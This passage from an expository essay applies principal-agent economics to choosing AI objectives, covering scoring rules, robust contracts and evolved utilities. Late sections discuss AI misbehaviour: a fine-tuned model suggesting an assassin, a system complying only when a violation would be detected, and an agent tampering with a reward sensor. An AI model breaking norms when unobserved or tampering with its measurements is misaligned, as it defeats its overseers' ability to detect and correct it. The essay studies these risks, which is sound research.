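To see why almost nothing else passes, suppose that taking A instead of B gains the principal 2 in state H and loses her 1 in state L. She is indifferent when the probability of H is 1/3. The agent must be indifferent there too, so its gain in H must be twice its loss in L. It must also prefer A when it is certain of H, so its gains and losses are a positive multiple of hers. With more states, the same argument applies to every pair in which one state favours A and the other favours B, and the multiple must be the same for every pair.

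A third action, C, ties the multiples together. The gain from taking A instead of C is the gain from A over B plus the gain from B over C. If these two gains follow different patterns across the states, the sums match only if all three multiples are equal. The utility function therefore has the form

U(x, σ) = wϕ(x, σ) + k(σ), with w > 0.

*Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) proves this for games, in which the unknown state is what the other players will do. There are two kinds of exception. If A is better than B in every state, the agent only has to prefer A in every state, by any amounts. If the gains for different pairs of actions follow the same pattern across states, the multiples can differ between pairs. For example, if an agent can stake 0, 1 or 2 on a bet that wins or loses the stake, and it values winning or losing 2 as if it were 10, it still ranks the three stakes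 correctly at every belief.

More utility functions pass the check if only the agent's best action has to match the principal's. Morris and Ui show that the agent's gain from switching between two actions must then be a multiple of the principal's only if those actions can tie for best at some belief. In an example adapted from theirs, the principal's payoffs are as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
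|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 1 |

A and C never tie for best, because B beats at least one of them at every belief. The principal can therefore multiply A's payoffs by 10 in the agent's utility function without changing which action is best. But if B becomes unavailable when the states have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the principal expects −0.6 from A and −0.9 from C, so she prefers A. The agent expects −6 from A and −0.9 from C, so it takes C.

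Now suppose that the principal does have a signal s, independent of the agent's given the state. For any posterior the agent might have, she wants it to rank actions as someone would who also knew s. We can apply the same argument to ϕ(x, σ) · P(s | σ) instead of ϕ(x, σ), which gives

U(x, σ) = wϕ(x, σ) · P(s | σ) + k(σ).

This is likelihood weighting, apart from the constant w and the term k(σ). So, up to w and k(σ), likelihood weighting is the only way to make the agent rank actions correctly whatever it has learned, and an action bonus can't do this.

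### Fixed utilities and learned probabilities

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, reaches a similar conclusion about individuals who don't form beliefs. They choose repeatedly between gambles whose probabilities they don't know (a bandit problem). If their utility function is based on the expected number of offspring from each outcome, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly to any probabilities. Conversely, the choices made under any rule that is optimal for all probabilities must imply this utility function.

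Natural selection can therefore fix the utilities and let individuals learn the probabilities. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with an individual who divides its time between foods and knows how likely it is to find each one in each place. Suppose its rate of offspring is √m + √f, where m and f are the amounts of meat and fruit it gets. If a day of hunting yields 0.8 units of meat and a day of gathering yields 0.2 units of fruit, the individual does best by hunting 80% of the time, which gives a rate of 1. If the two yields then swap, an individual with this rate as its utility function switches to hunting 20% of the time and keeps a rate of 1. If it instead had an inborn habit of hunting 80% of the time, its rate would fall to 0.8. The utility function keeps this advantage only as long as food affects offspring in the same way as before.

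### Paying an expert whose beliefs are unknown

The same restriction appears when a principal pays for advice. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, sees what happens, and pays the expert. She doesn't know his beliefs, so she wants a payment rule that makes honesty optimal whatever he believes.

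Rewarding an expert only for accurate predictions can lead him to recommend a bad action. Suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, honest predictions get him 1 for the bad action, because he can predict its outcome perfectly, but only 0.25 for the best action, so he recommends the bad one.

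Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, the payment must be a constant plus a non-negative multiple of the principal's utility. The constant and the multiple can both depend on the expert's report. The payment has no equivalent of the term k(σ) because the principal never sees what the other actions would have led to.

They interpret these payments as shares in the principal's project. Suppose the expert can buy shares at a price that starts at 0 and rises continuously, by 1 per share, and each share pays the principal's utility, y. If he expects a y of 6 from the best action, he buys 6 shares for a total of 18 and expects to receive 36, a profit of 18. If he recommended an action with an expected y of 4, he would buy 4 shares and expect a profit of only 8. He therefore recommends the best action, and the number of shares he buys reveals the y he expects from it. The principal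 can't also reward him for revealing anything else about the outcome, such as how uncertain it is, without sometimes giving him a reason to recommend the wrong action.

The principal can get around this limit by changing the procedure. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a method from Chen, Kash and colleagues in which the principal chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action she took. If she takes an inferior action 1% of the time, she multiplies the score for that prediction by 100. The expert then has a reason to predict honestly for every action, but the principal sometimes has to take an action she knows is worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead uses two or more experts in a zero-sum competition, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. The principal judges each action by the most favourable prediction any expert makes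 about it, and in every equilibrium she chooses the best action.

### When the agent's options are unknown

The principal may also not know everything the agent can do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but thinks there may be others. She can't impose fines, and she judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to.

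A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, guarantees the principal a minimum expected profit. Suppose she pays him one third of output, and a known action would give him an expected 400 after his costs. Whatever else he can do, he will only choose an action that gives him at least 400 on average after costs. She keeps twice what she pays him, so she gets at least 800 on average.

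Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best linear one. For any other contract, he plots pay against output and finds the worst point that the agent might choose. He then draws a straight line through this point that is never below the original contract, and uses the line as a new contract. The agent can earn at least as much as before, and his interests now match the employer's more closely, so her guarantee is at least as good.

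Other contracts can exploit what the employer knows, but they are riskier. Suppose output can be 0, 50 or 100, and she knows of two actions. Low effort costs the agent nothing and produces 100 with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.3. High effort costs him 10 and produces 100 or 50 with equal probability. If these are his only actions and he breaks ties in her favour, the cheapest way to get high effort is to pay 25 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise.

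| Contract | Employer's payoff if she knows all the actions | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 25 for an output of 100 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| 36.5% of output | 47.6 | 30.2 |

Carroll's textbook chapter *Contract Theory* (2021) describes what can go wrong with contracts that reward only the highest output. Here, the agent might have another action that costs 9 and produces 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. He would prefer it to high effort under the first contract, reducing the employer's payoff to 37.5, but would still choose high effort under the second.

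A principal who writes the utility function and pays nothing can do better than either contract. If the agent's utility is ky minus its costs, the agent will only choose an action with an expected output of at least 75 − 10/k. Setting k = 10 guarantees her an expected output of at least 74. She keeps all the output, but the agent's utility is still linear in her payoff, as in the result for unknown beliefs.

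Kambhampati (2022) shows in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that whenever the best linear contract pays a positive share, the employer can improve her guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts. Randomizing helps only if she judges the lottery as a whole by its worst case.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, considers an employer who knows the agent's options but not his beliefs. In one example, output is between 0 and 160. Low, middle and high effort produce 40, 80 and 120 on average and cost the agent 0, 5 and 20. Both sides know these averages, but the employer doesn't know how widely the agent thinks output varies around them. Under a linear contract, his expected pay depends only on average output, so she can predict his choice. The cheapest linear contract that ensures high effort pays him 3/8 of output and leaves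 her with 75 on average.

The employer can instead guarantee herself 80 by giving the agent everything above 80. He might then choose middle effort if he thinks output varies widely, but he will never choose low effort. She believes each effort level produces its average output for certain, so she expects to keep 80 after either middle or high effort. But if output can be as high as 250, the linear contract is best again. Rosenthal shows more generally that linear contracts are optimal when the range of possible output is wide enough compared with the range of average outputs.

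### Testing the bonus on new cases

The example with normal errors shows how much an action bonus depends on the agent's information. In that example, the payoff was −(x − σ)², s was 10, t was 14, and the error variances were 1 and 3. The bonus −3(x − 10)² induced the right action, 11. The table shows what happens if the principal keeps the same utility function but one of her assumptions is wrong.

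| Situation | Right action | U = y | Action bonus | Likelihood weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 11 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Agent's error variance is 0.1 | 13.64 | 14 | 11 | 13.64 |
| Agent already knows s | 11 | 11 | 10.25 | 10.57 |
| World has changed, and s should be 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 11 |

In the second row, the agent's signal is ten times as precise as the principal's, so the right action is (10 × 14 + 10)/11 = 13.64. The agent with the bonus still chooses 11, because the bonus fixes the weights at one quarter for its own estimate and three quarters for s. The bonus should have a weight of 0.1 instead of 3. Averaged over all signals, the agent loses 0.57 with a weight of 3 and 0.10 with no bonus. Likelihood weighting gives the right action because the agent combines the weights with its own posterior, which is now much narrower.

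In the third row, the agent counts s twice. Its own estimate of 11 already includes s, and the bonus then pulls it towards 10 again, to (11 + 3 × 10)/4 = 10.25. Likelihood weighting also counts s twice, because it multiplies the agent's posterior, which already reflects s, by the likelihood of s. The effect is smaller because likelihood weighting takes into account that the agent's posterior has become more precise.

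The agent might learn s from someone else, from experience, or by studying its own preferences. If the principal were sure that it would, she should use U = y. But double counting s does much less harm than leaving it out. If the agent knows s, the bonus raises the average loss from 0.75 to 0.89. If the agent doesn't know s, using U = y raises the average loss from 0.75 to 3. With these numbers, the principal should keep the bonus unless she is at least 94% sure that the agent will know s.

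In the last row, the principal's own information is out of date. Likelihood weighting protects her from mistakes about what the agent knows, but not from mistakes in her own information, because both formulas have s = 10 built in. The agent therefore chooses 11 when it should choose 14. If s is out of date by d, the average loss is 0.75 + 0.5625d², which exceeds the loss of 3 from U = y when d is greater than 2.

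### When posteriors are almost the same

A small error in the agent's beliefs can also make its signal useless. In the example of the gauge that reads backwards, the principal wants A after a low reading and B after a high one. Suppose the agent's probability of H is 0.49 after a low reading and 0.51 after a high one. The utilities that match the principal's expected payoffs make it switch from A to B at 0.5:

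| Agent's probability of H | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| 0.53 | −0.1 | 1.1 | B |

If both posteriors rise by 0.02, they become 0.51 and 0.53, and the agent takes B after either reading. The principal's average payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the same as she could get without a gauge. This shift happens if the agent starts out giving H a probability of just 0.52 instead of 0.50.

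Larger utilities don't help, because they increase the agent's margin of preference at 0.49 and 0.51 and the effect of the error by the same factor. Robustness to the error depends on the distance from each posterior to the cutoff, which is only 0.01 here. With posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6, the distance would be 0.1, and a shift of 0.02 would not change the agent's choices.

The principal can check for this problem in advance by including an inequality in the earlier linear programme for each posterior the agent might have after each signal. If the possible posteriors form a range, she only needs to check its extremes, because expected utility is linear in the belief. If each posterior could be off by 0.02 in either direction, the programme has a solution for 0.4 and 0.6 but not for 0.49 and 0.51, because the latter two ranges overlap and the agent would have to take different actions at the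 same belief.

### Falling birth rates as a possible example

People's inherited preferences may be similarly out of date. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as incomes rose. They take this as evidence that people value things besides offspring, since people now readily give up expected offspring to consume more. They suggest that preferences that were optimal for hunter-gatherers may no longer be optimal today, especially now that contraception exists. For example, an inherited desire for sex still affects what people do, but sex leads to children less often.

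The taste for sweet and fatty foods is another common example. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, calls such accounts "mismatch" stories and says they are popular in evolutionary psychology.

Falling birth rates fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. Rayo and Robson's model doesn't predict that births will fall when incomes rise. Out-of-date preferences could also have led richer people to have more children than was best for their fitness. The payoff in the model is also the number of offspring adjusted for quality, so parents who have fewer children and invest more in each may lose less fitness than the number of births suggests. We would need to count later descendants to know how large the mistake is.

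Vromen (2003) raises a more general objection to this kind of account in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He argues that Robson's explanations of why people evolved fixed utility functions and the ability to choose flexibly overlook relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. If he is right, an out-of-date utility function may be the wrong way to describe what happened to birth rates.

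## Choosing an objective when the target cannot be induced

When no available utility function induces the target, the principal can look for the best result that an available one can induce, which economists call the second best. In the A, B, A problem, we found it by checking all eight rules. Samuelson and Swinkels work out a second best in more detail for an agent that is designed by natural selection and reads all its signals in the same way. Their solution includes utilities that look irrational, such as a dislike of leaving food on the table.

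### One rule for every signal

In the model, an animal accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. It then succeeds or fails, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both p and q vary from one situation to the next, and the animal gets a separate signal about each.

The animal must use one rule to turn every signal into an estimate, so it can't learn to trust some signals more than others. Success is worth 1 to the animal and failure 0, and natural selection can add a bonus b for accepting. Let d be the animal's estimate of p minus its estimate of q. It accepts when d + b is above zero.

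In one of their examples, q is always 1/3, and p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The animal sees p exactly, but its signal about q is just a random number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the true value of q. The target is to accept whenever p exceeds 1/3.

No bonus induces this target. The animal should accept if p is 0.5 and the signal about q is 0.9, which requires a bonus above 0.4. It should also reject if p is 0.2 and the signal is 0.1, which requires a bonus below −0.1. The best bonus is 1/3, which recovers four ninths of what the animal loses by misreading its signal.

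| Behaviour | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.0% |
| Bonus of 1/3 for accepting | 52.5% |
| Target | 55.6% |

To find the best bonus, we look at the situations in which the animal is indifferent, where d = −b. A slightly larger bonus changes its choice only in these situations. If accepting is better there on average, the bonus should be larger, and if it is worse, the bonus should be smaller. The best bonus therefore satisfies

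E[p − q | d = −b] = 0.

The animal should be indifferent at exactly the estimate d where someone who interpreted d correctly would be indifferent. In the example, the true difference p − q averages 1/6 + d/2 when the animal's estimate is d. This average is zero at d = −1/3, so the bonus is 1/3.

By the same condition, a bonus of zero is best if and only if accepting and rejecting are equally good, on average, in the cases where the animal thinks they are. This is always true of an animal that processes its signals flawlessly. It can also be true of one that doesn't, but only if the mistakes a small bonus would correct exactly balance the mistakes it would cause, and almost any change in the probabilities would upset that balance. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore conclude that utility for outcomes alone is optimal "if and generically only if" the agent processes its signals flawlessly.

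A better rule for reading signals wouldn't remove the need for bonuses. In the example, some rules make the best bonus zero, but each does so for only one value of q. An animal that faces many different values of q would still need a bonus for nearly all of them.

The best bonus depends only on cases where the animal is indifferent, so it can push the animal further in the direction in which it already errs on average. Suppose the true difference p − q averages 0.1 + 0.5d when the animal's estimate of it is d, and these estimates average 0.6. The animal then overrates the option, since the true difference averages only 0.4. But when its estimate is −0.2, the true difference averages zero, so the best bonus is 0.2. If its estimates were less informative and the true difference averaged 0.1 + 0.1d, the best bonus would be 1, and the animal would always accept. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest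 that this is why people can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds, since we are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

The example also depends on the restriction that success has the same utility after either action. If the animal instead got 1 for success after accepting, 0 for failure after accepting, and 1/3 whenever it rejected, it would accept exactly when p exceeded 1/3, and its useless signal about q would no longer affect its choice.

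### Why options not chosen can matter

Suppose the animal sometimes has to hunt for a steak and sometimes finds one already in front of it. Hunting conditions change quickly, and the animal can learn about them, so if it thinks a hunt is too dangerous, it is often right. The risk of famine has been much more stable, but the animal can learn little about it from a few years of plenty, so if it thinks food is plentiful enough to leave a steak uneaten, it is often wrong.

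A single utility for eating steak can't be right both when an animal has to hunt for steak and when steak is in front of it. If the utility is high, the animal goes on dangerous hunts, and if it is low, the animal leaves food that it should eat. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the animal does better with a moderate utility for eating steak and a penalty for leaving steak that is in front of it.

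They give a numerical example in which q is always 1/2. The animal again sees p exactly and gets a useless signal about q.

| | Steak to be hunted | Steak in front of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Range of p, all values equally likely | 1/8 to 1 | 3/8 to 3/4 |
| Best total push towards eating | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Utility for eating | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Utility for not eating | 0 | −1/4 |

Eating is equally valuable on average in the two situations. But p varies more for the hunted steak, so the animal learns more by seeing it, and natural selection should interfere less with the animal's judgement.

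The penalty causes internal conflict. If the animal sees a steak and leaves it, its utility is 1/4 lower than if it had never seen the steak, which is as bad for it as a 25-percentage-point drop in its chance of success. A dieter who is certain to order the salad therefore has a reason to avoid the steakhouse. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this conflict would have been useful in the environment where it evolved, so it is not the result of a later change in environment. It also does not require impatience, since people can find it painful to resist food on the table and easy to resist the same food in a cupboard, within a few minutes.

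The best utility function doesn't always create temptation. If p ranges from 0 to 7/8 for the hunted steak and from 1/4 to 5/8 for the one at hand, the best utility function discourages eating in both situations and gives the animal an extra 1/4 for leaving the steak it can see. Samuelson and Swinkels expect temptation to be more common, but they base this on a judgement about what people's information is usually like, which the model doesn't imply.

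Under a different limit on the utility function, natural selection misleads the agent about its own future. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, assume that utility must lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent can't distinguish utilities that are very close. Suppose an individual could have between 0 and 10 offspring and can't distinguish utilities less than 0.01 apart. If utility rises at a constant rate over the whole range, the individual notices only differences of at least 0.1 offspring. Once its early choices have narrowed the range to between 6 and 7, a steeper utility function over that range would let it notice differences of 0.01.

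But if the individual knew that its utility would be rescaled in this way, it would have less reason to aim for the higher range, so it does best if it doesn't foresee the change. Robson and Samuelson suggest that this is why people expect to be much happier in California, even though people who live there are no happier than anyone else.

### Four ways to respond to a failed test

A principal who isn't satisfied with the second best can tell the agent what she knows, let the reward measure more, or let the utility function depend on the agent's signal. In the A, B, A problem, each of these can raise her average payoff from 0.633 to 0.733, so none is worth more than 0.1 per decision to her.

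If she tells the agent her signal, U = y is enough to induce the target. She can also prepare for messages that don't arrive. When her signal is s, she can set the agent's utility to her payoff plus a bonus of 0.3 for A. The agent then takes A whenever its probability of H is above 0.35. Without the message, that probability is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, so the agent always takes A, which is a second-best rule. With the message, it is 0.7, 0.3 or 0.8, so the agent follows the target. A bonus of 0.1 for A has the same effect when her signal is s′. If half the messages arrive, she gets 0.683 on average. The agent counts s twice when it has both the message and the bonus, but here the bonus is too small to change its choice.

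How hard it is to inform the agent depends on how much it would have to understand. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that selection can easily produce animals that differ slightly in how much they like carrots, and then favor the taste that works best. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would be far harder. They estimate that a description of basic grammar, some of which people seem to be born with, would fill a couple of dozen pages, while even today's knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

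Information may also fail to change what an agent wants, and this is sometimes useful. Many people stay afraid of snakes even after hearing that a swamp has none. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, with no other sign of danger. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and keeps crossing it has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A poisonous mushroom that kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest ill is more dangerous the first time, but the survivors stop eating it. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more valuable for snakes than for mushrooms.

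The next option is to make the reward depend on more information. In the A, B, A problem, the principal needs evidence about what the agent saw, because utility already depends on the exact action and state. Suppose a sensor goes off 60% of the time after the middle signal and 20% of the time after the low or high signal, whatever the state. When the principal's signal is s, she can give the agent 0.4 for taking A, 1 for taking B if the sensor goes off, and 0 for taking B if it doesn't. The agent expects 0.2 from B after a low or high signal and 0.6 after a middle one, so it follows the target. When her signal is s′, she swaps the rewards for A and B.

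The principal has to pay for the sensor and stop the agent from tampering with it. The sensor also has to be reasonably informative. If it went off only 21% of the time after the middle signal, the agent's preference for the right action would shrink to 0.005, even if the principal adjusted the reward for A. As with the gauge, larger rewards wouldn't protect her against small errors in her estimates.

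If the utility function can depend directly on the agent's signal, the principal can reward the prescribed action, as she did with the automaton. This usually requires a long list of instructions, but here she only needs to distinguish the middle signal from the other two. Samuelson and Swinkels' penalty for leaving a visible steak uneaten is a limited version of this remedy, because it depends on one easily recognised cue and the animal still uses its own judgement for everything else.

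When only the agent sees its signal, the principal can ask it to report its probability of H. She pays 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the result, counting H as 1 and L as 0, and subtracts 1 if the agent's action isn't the one the target prescribes for that report. After the middle signal, an honest report earns 0.75 on average and a report of 0.4 or 0.6 earns 0.74. Honesty is better by at least 0.01 after the other signals too, so the agent reports honestly and follows the target. This scheme would fail if the target prescribed different actions for two signals that led to the same probability of H.

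Developers can also require AI agents to get approval before an action takes effect. Bergemann and colleagues count an agent's proposed action among the reports on which a designer can base her decisions. The principal can use her own signal when she decides, but she has to spend time on each case. If the agent's utility depends only on the action and the state, she can't save time in the A, B, A problem by having it take A after the low and high signals and consult her only after the middle one. Consulting her would replace B in the same pattern, which no such utility can induce.

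Accepting the second best requires no new information or equipment, but the principal still has to choose between rules. When her signal is s, always taking A and taking A only after the high signal both give her 0.6. Always taking A is safer, because a large enough bonus for A makes the agent take it whatever it believes, and she could get the same result by forbidding B. Taking A only after the high signal requires the agent to switch actions at a belief between 0.5 and 0.6, so an error of 0.05 in its beliefs can change its choice.

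### What a failed test means for AI objectives

For an AI system, the developer knows s, but the system doesn't know it when it acts. If the target fails the test, the developer won't find a better reward by searching longer among functions of the same measurements. She has to change what the system knows or what the reward can depend on.

A system can fail the test without having bad values. The agent in the A, B, A problem has only the preferences the principal gives it, and it still can't follow the target. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures that come from an AI's objectives from those that come from information, and argues that the information failures don't reduce to technical difficulty or moral disagreement.

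A system could still behave as the developer wants when the target fails the test, because the test covers only agents that maximise expected utility given their own beliefs. For example, a system trained to copy examples of the right action after each signal could follow A, B, A as a habit, much like the automaton described earlier.

Passing the test shows that a suitable objective exists, but the developer might still be unable to write it down, and training might produce a different one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, illustrate the second problem with a language model that developers trained to write insecure code. The trained model also suggested an assassin to a user who complained about their spouse, which the original model hadn't done.

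### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the difficulty of specifying an objective to that of writing a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts and reward functions both have gaps, for similar reasons.

| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in AI |
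|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | The designer doesn't foresee some side effects |
| Drafting more terms is costly | Engineering a more detailed reward is costly |
| A court couldn't verify the relevant facts | No known method can learn the relevant reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |

They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learns a route while the room is empty, and later someone puts a vase in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract would walk around it, because she knows that breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. Laws and social norms add unwritten terms to her contract.

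Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that designers can't solve this by listing the norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, perhaps nobody cares about the vase, though the patients might if it is sacred to them. They propose building AI systems that can predict how a community would judge an action in context and that count predicted disapproval as a loss. They compare this to the way people internalise criticism as shame or guilt.

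The vase and the A, B, A problem call for different solutions. Adding the term that the designer left out of the reward would solve the vase problem. In the A, B, A problem, the reward already covers every action in every state and still doesn't work. To work, it would also have to depend on what the agent saw. An agent that consulted the community could help in both cases, but in the A, B, A problem only if the community knew s.

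They also draw a lesson from economics about rewards that cover only part of a job. If an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong reward for that task draws effort away from the others. The principal may therefore do better by making the reward weaker than she could. This is another kind of second best, in which she deliberately makes less use of a measurement.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison with contracts to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing AI agents in companies with a system of actual contracts that doesn't depend on what the agents prefer. It cites work by Tan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton that questions whether a utility function can capture even one person's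 values.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a community's norms by observation. A small model joined two others to answer difficult exam questions. The other two followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and withheld their reasoning from the newcomer if it broke the rule. Learning the rule would have made the newcomer's answers more accurate. But with only a record of the last ten discussions, the newcomer mostly failed to learn it, even when the researchers used a much stronger model.

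The newcomer did better when a separate component inferred the rule and edited its answers, but the component also copied habits that nobody enforced. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave the other models wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The best model for the editing component lost more than half of both its accuracy and its ability to follow the rule. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

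These results count against the part of the proposal that requires an AI to learn unfamiliar norms from other people's reactions. They are less relevant to the vase. Wynn and colleagues chose arbitrary rules that the models couldn't have seen in training, but language models are trained on many accounts of people breaking other people's belongings.

A more basic objection is that an AI able to predict disapproval may learn only to avoid getting caught. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training can't distinguish a system that always complies from one that complies only when someone would detect a violation. In the terms used here, breaking a norm only when nobody can tell is an undetectable deviation, so no reward can make the system strictly prefer to comply in those cases.

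*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* recommends making violations of a norm impossible when no gain should outweigh the norm and developers can specify the violations in advance. *Norms at a Price* (2026) also recommends removing forbidden options, and leaves cases that require interpretation to the system's dispositions and to oversight. Removing options works for clear prohibitions, as when developers deny a system access to a database. It doesn't help with the vase, where the right action depends on the context, and in the A, B, A problem it gives the principal no more than the second best.

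### Whether AI systems have utility functions

All of this assumes that the agent maximises a utility function, which may not be true of a trained AI system. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that even people don't need one. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, much as language models write. People ask what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and their preferences emerge from experience and culture.

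Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but claim that their theory can explain the same effects more simply, without requiring the researcher to choose numbers for the agent's utilities. If they are right, the effect of a reward depends on what the agent has learned to associate with such rewards, and the principal can't calculate it from expected utility alone.

Others find it useful to treat AI systems as maximisers. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, though it acknowledges that this partly treats the agent and the company behind it as one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires broadly, as representations of states to achieve or rankings of such states, and finds good reasons to say that many AI systems have desires in this sense.

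The experimental evidence is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, and another that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable. They also report that the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic reasoning. That result is weak evidence about current models, and Hadfield and Koh warn that such findings may not hold for later systems.

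Bergemann and colleagues reply that a utility function only has to describe a system's choices, as long as these are coherent. They expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent, because incoherent ones are less useful.

This reply removes the need to find a utility function inside the system, but the developer still has to check that the system's choices are coherent in the situations she cares about. She also can't use a utility function that describes the trained system to determine which reward would have produced a better system.

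The description is also informative only if it excludes some behaviour. If utility can depend on everything the system sees, any behaviour maximises some utility function, as in the automaton example. The linear programme we used to test a target can also test observed behaviour if utility can depend only on the action and the state. Suppose a developer sees a system choose A, B and A when she thinks its probabilities of H are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Then either she is wrong about what the system believes, or its utility depends on something besides the action and the state, or it isn't maximising expected utility.
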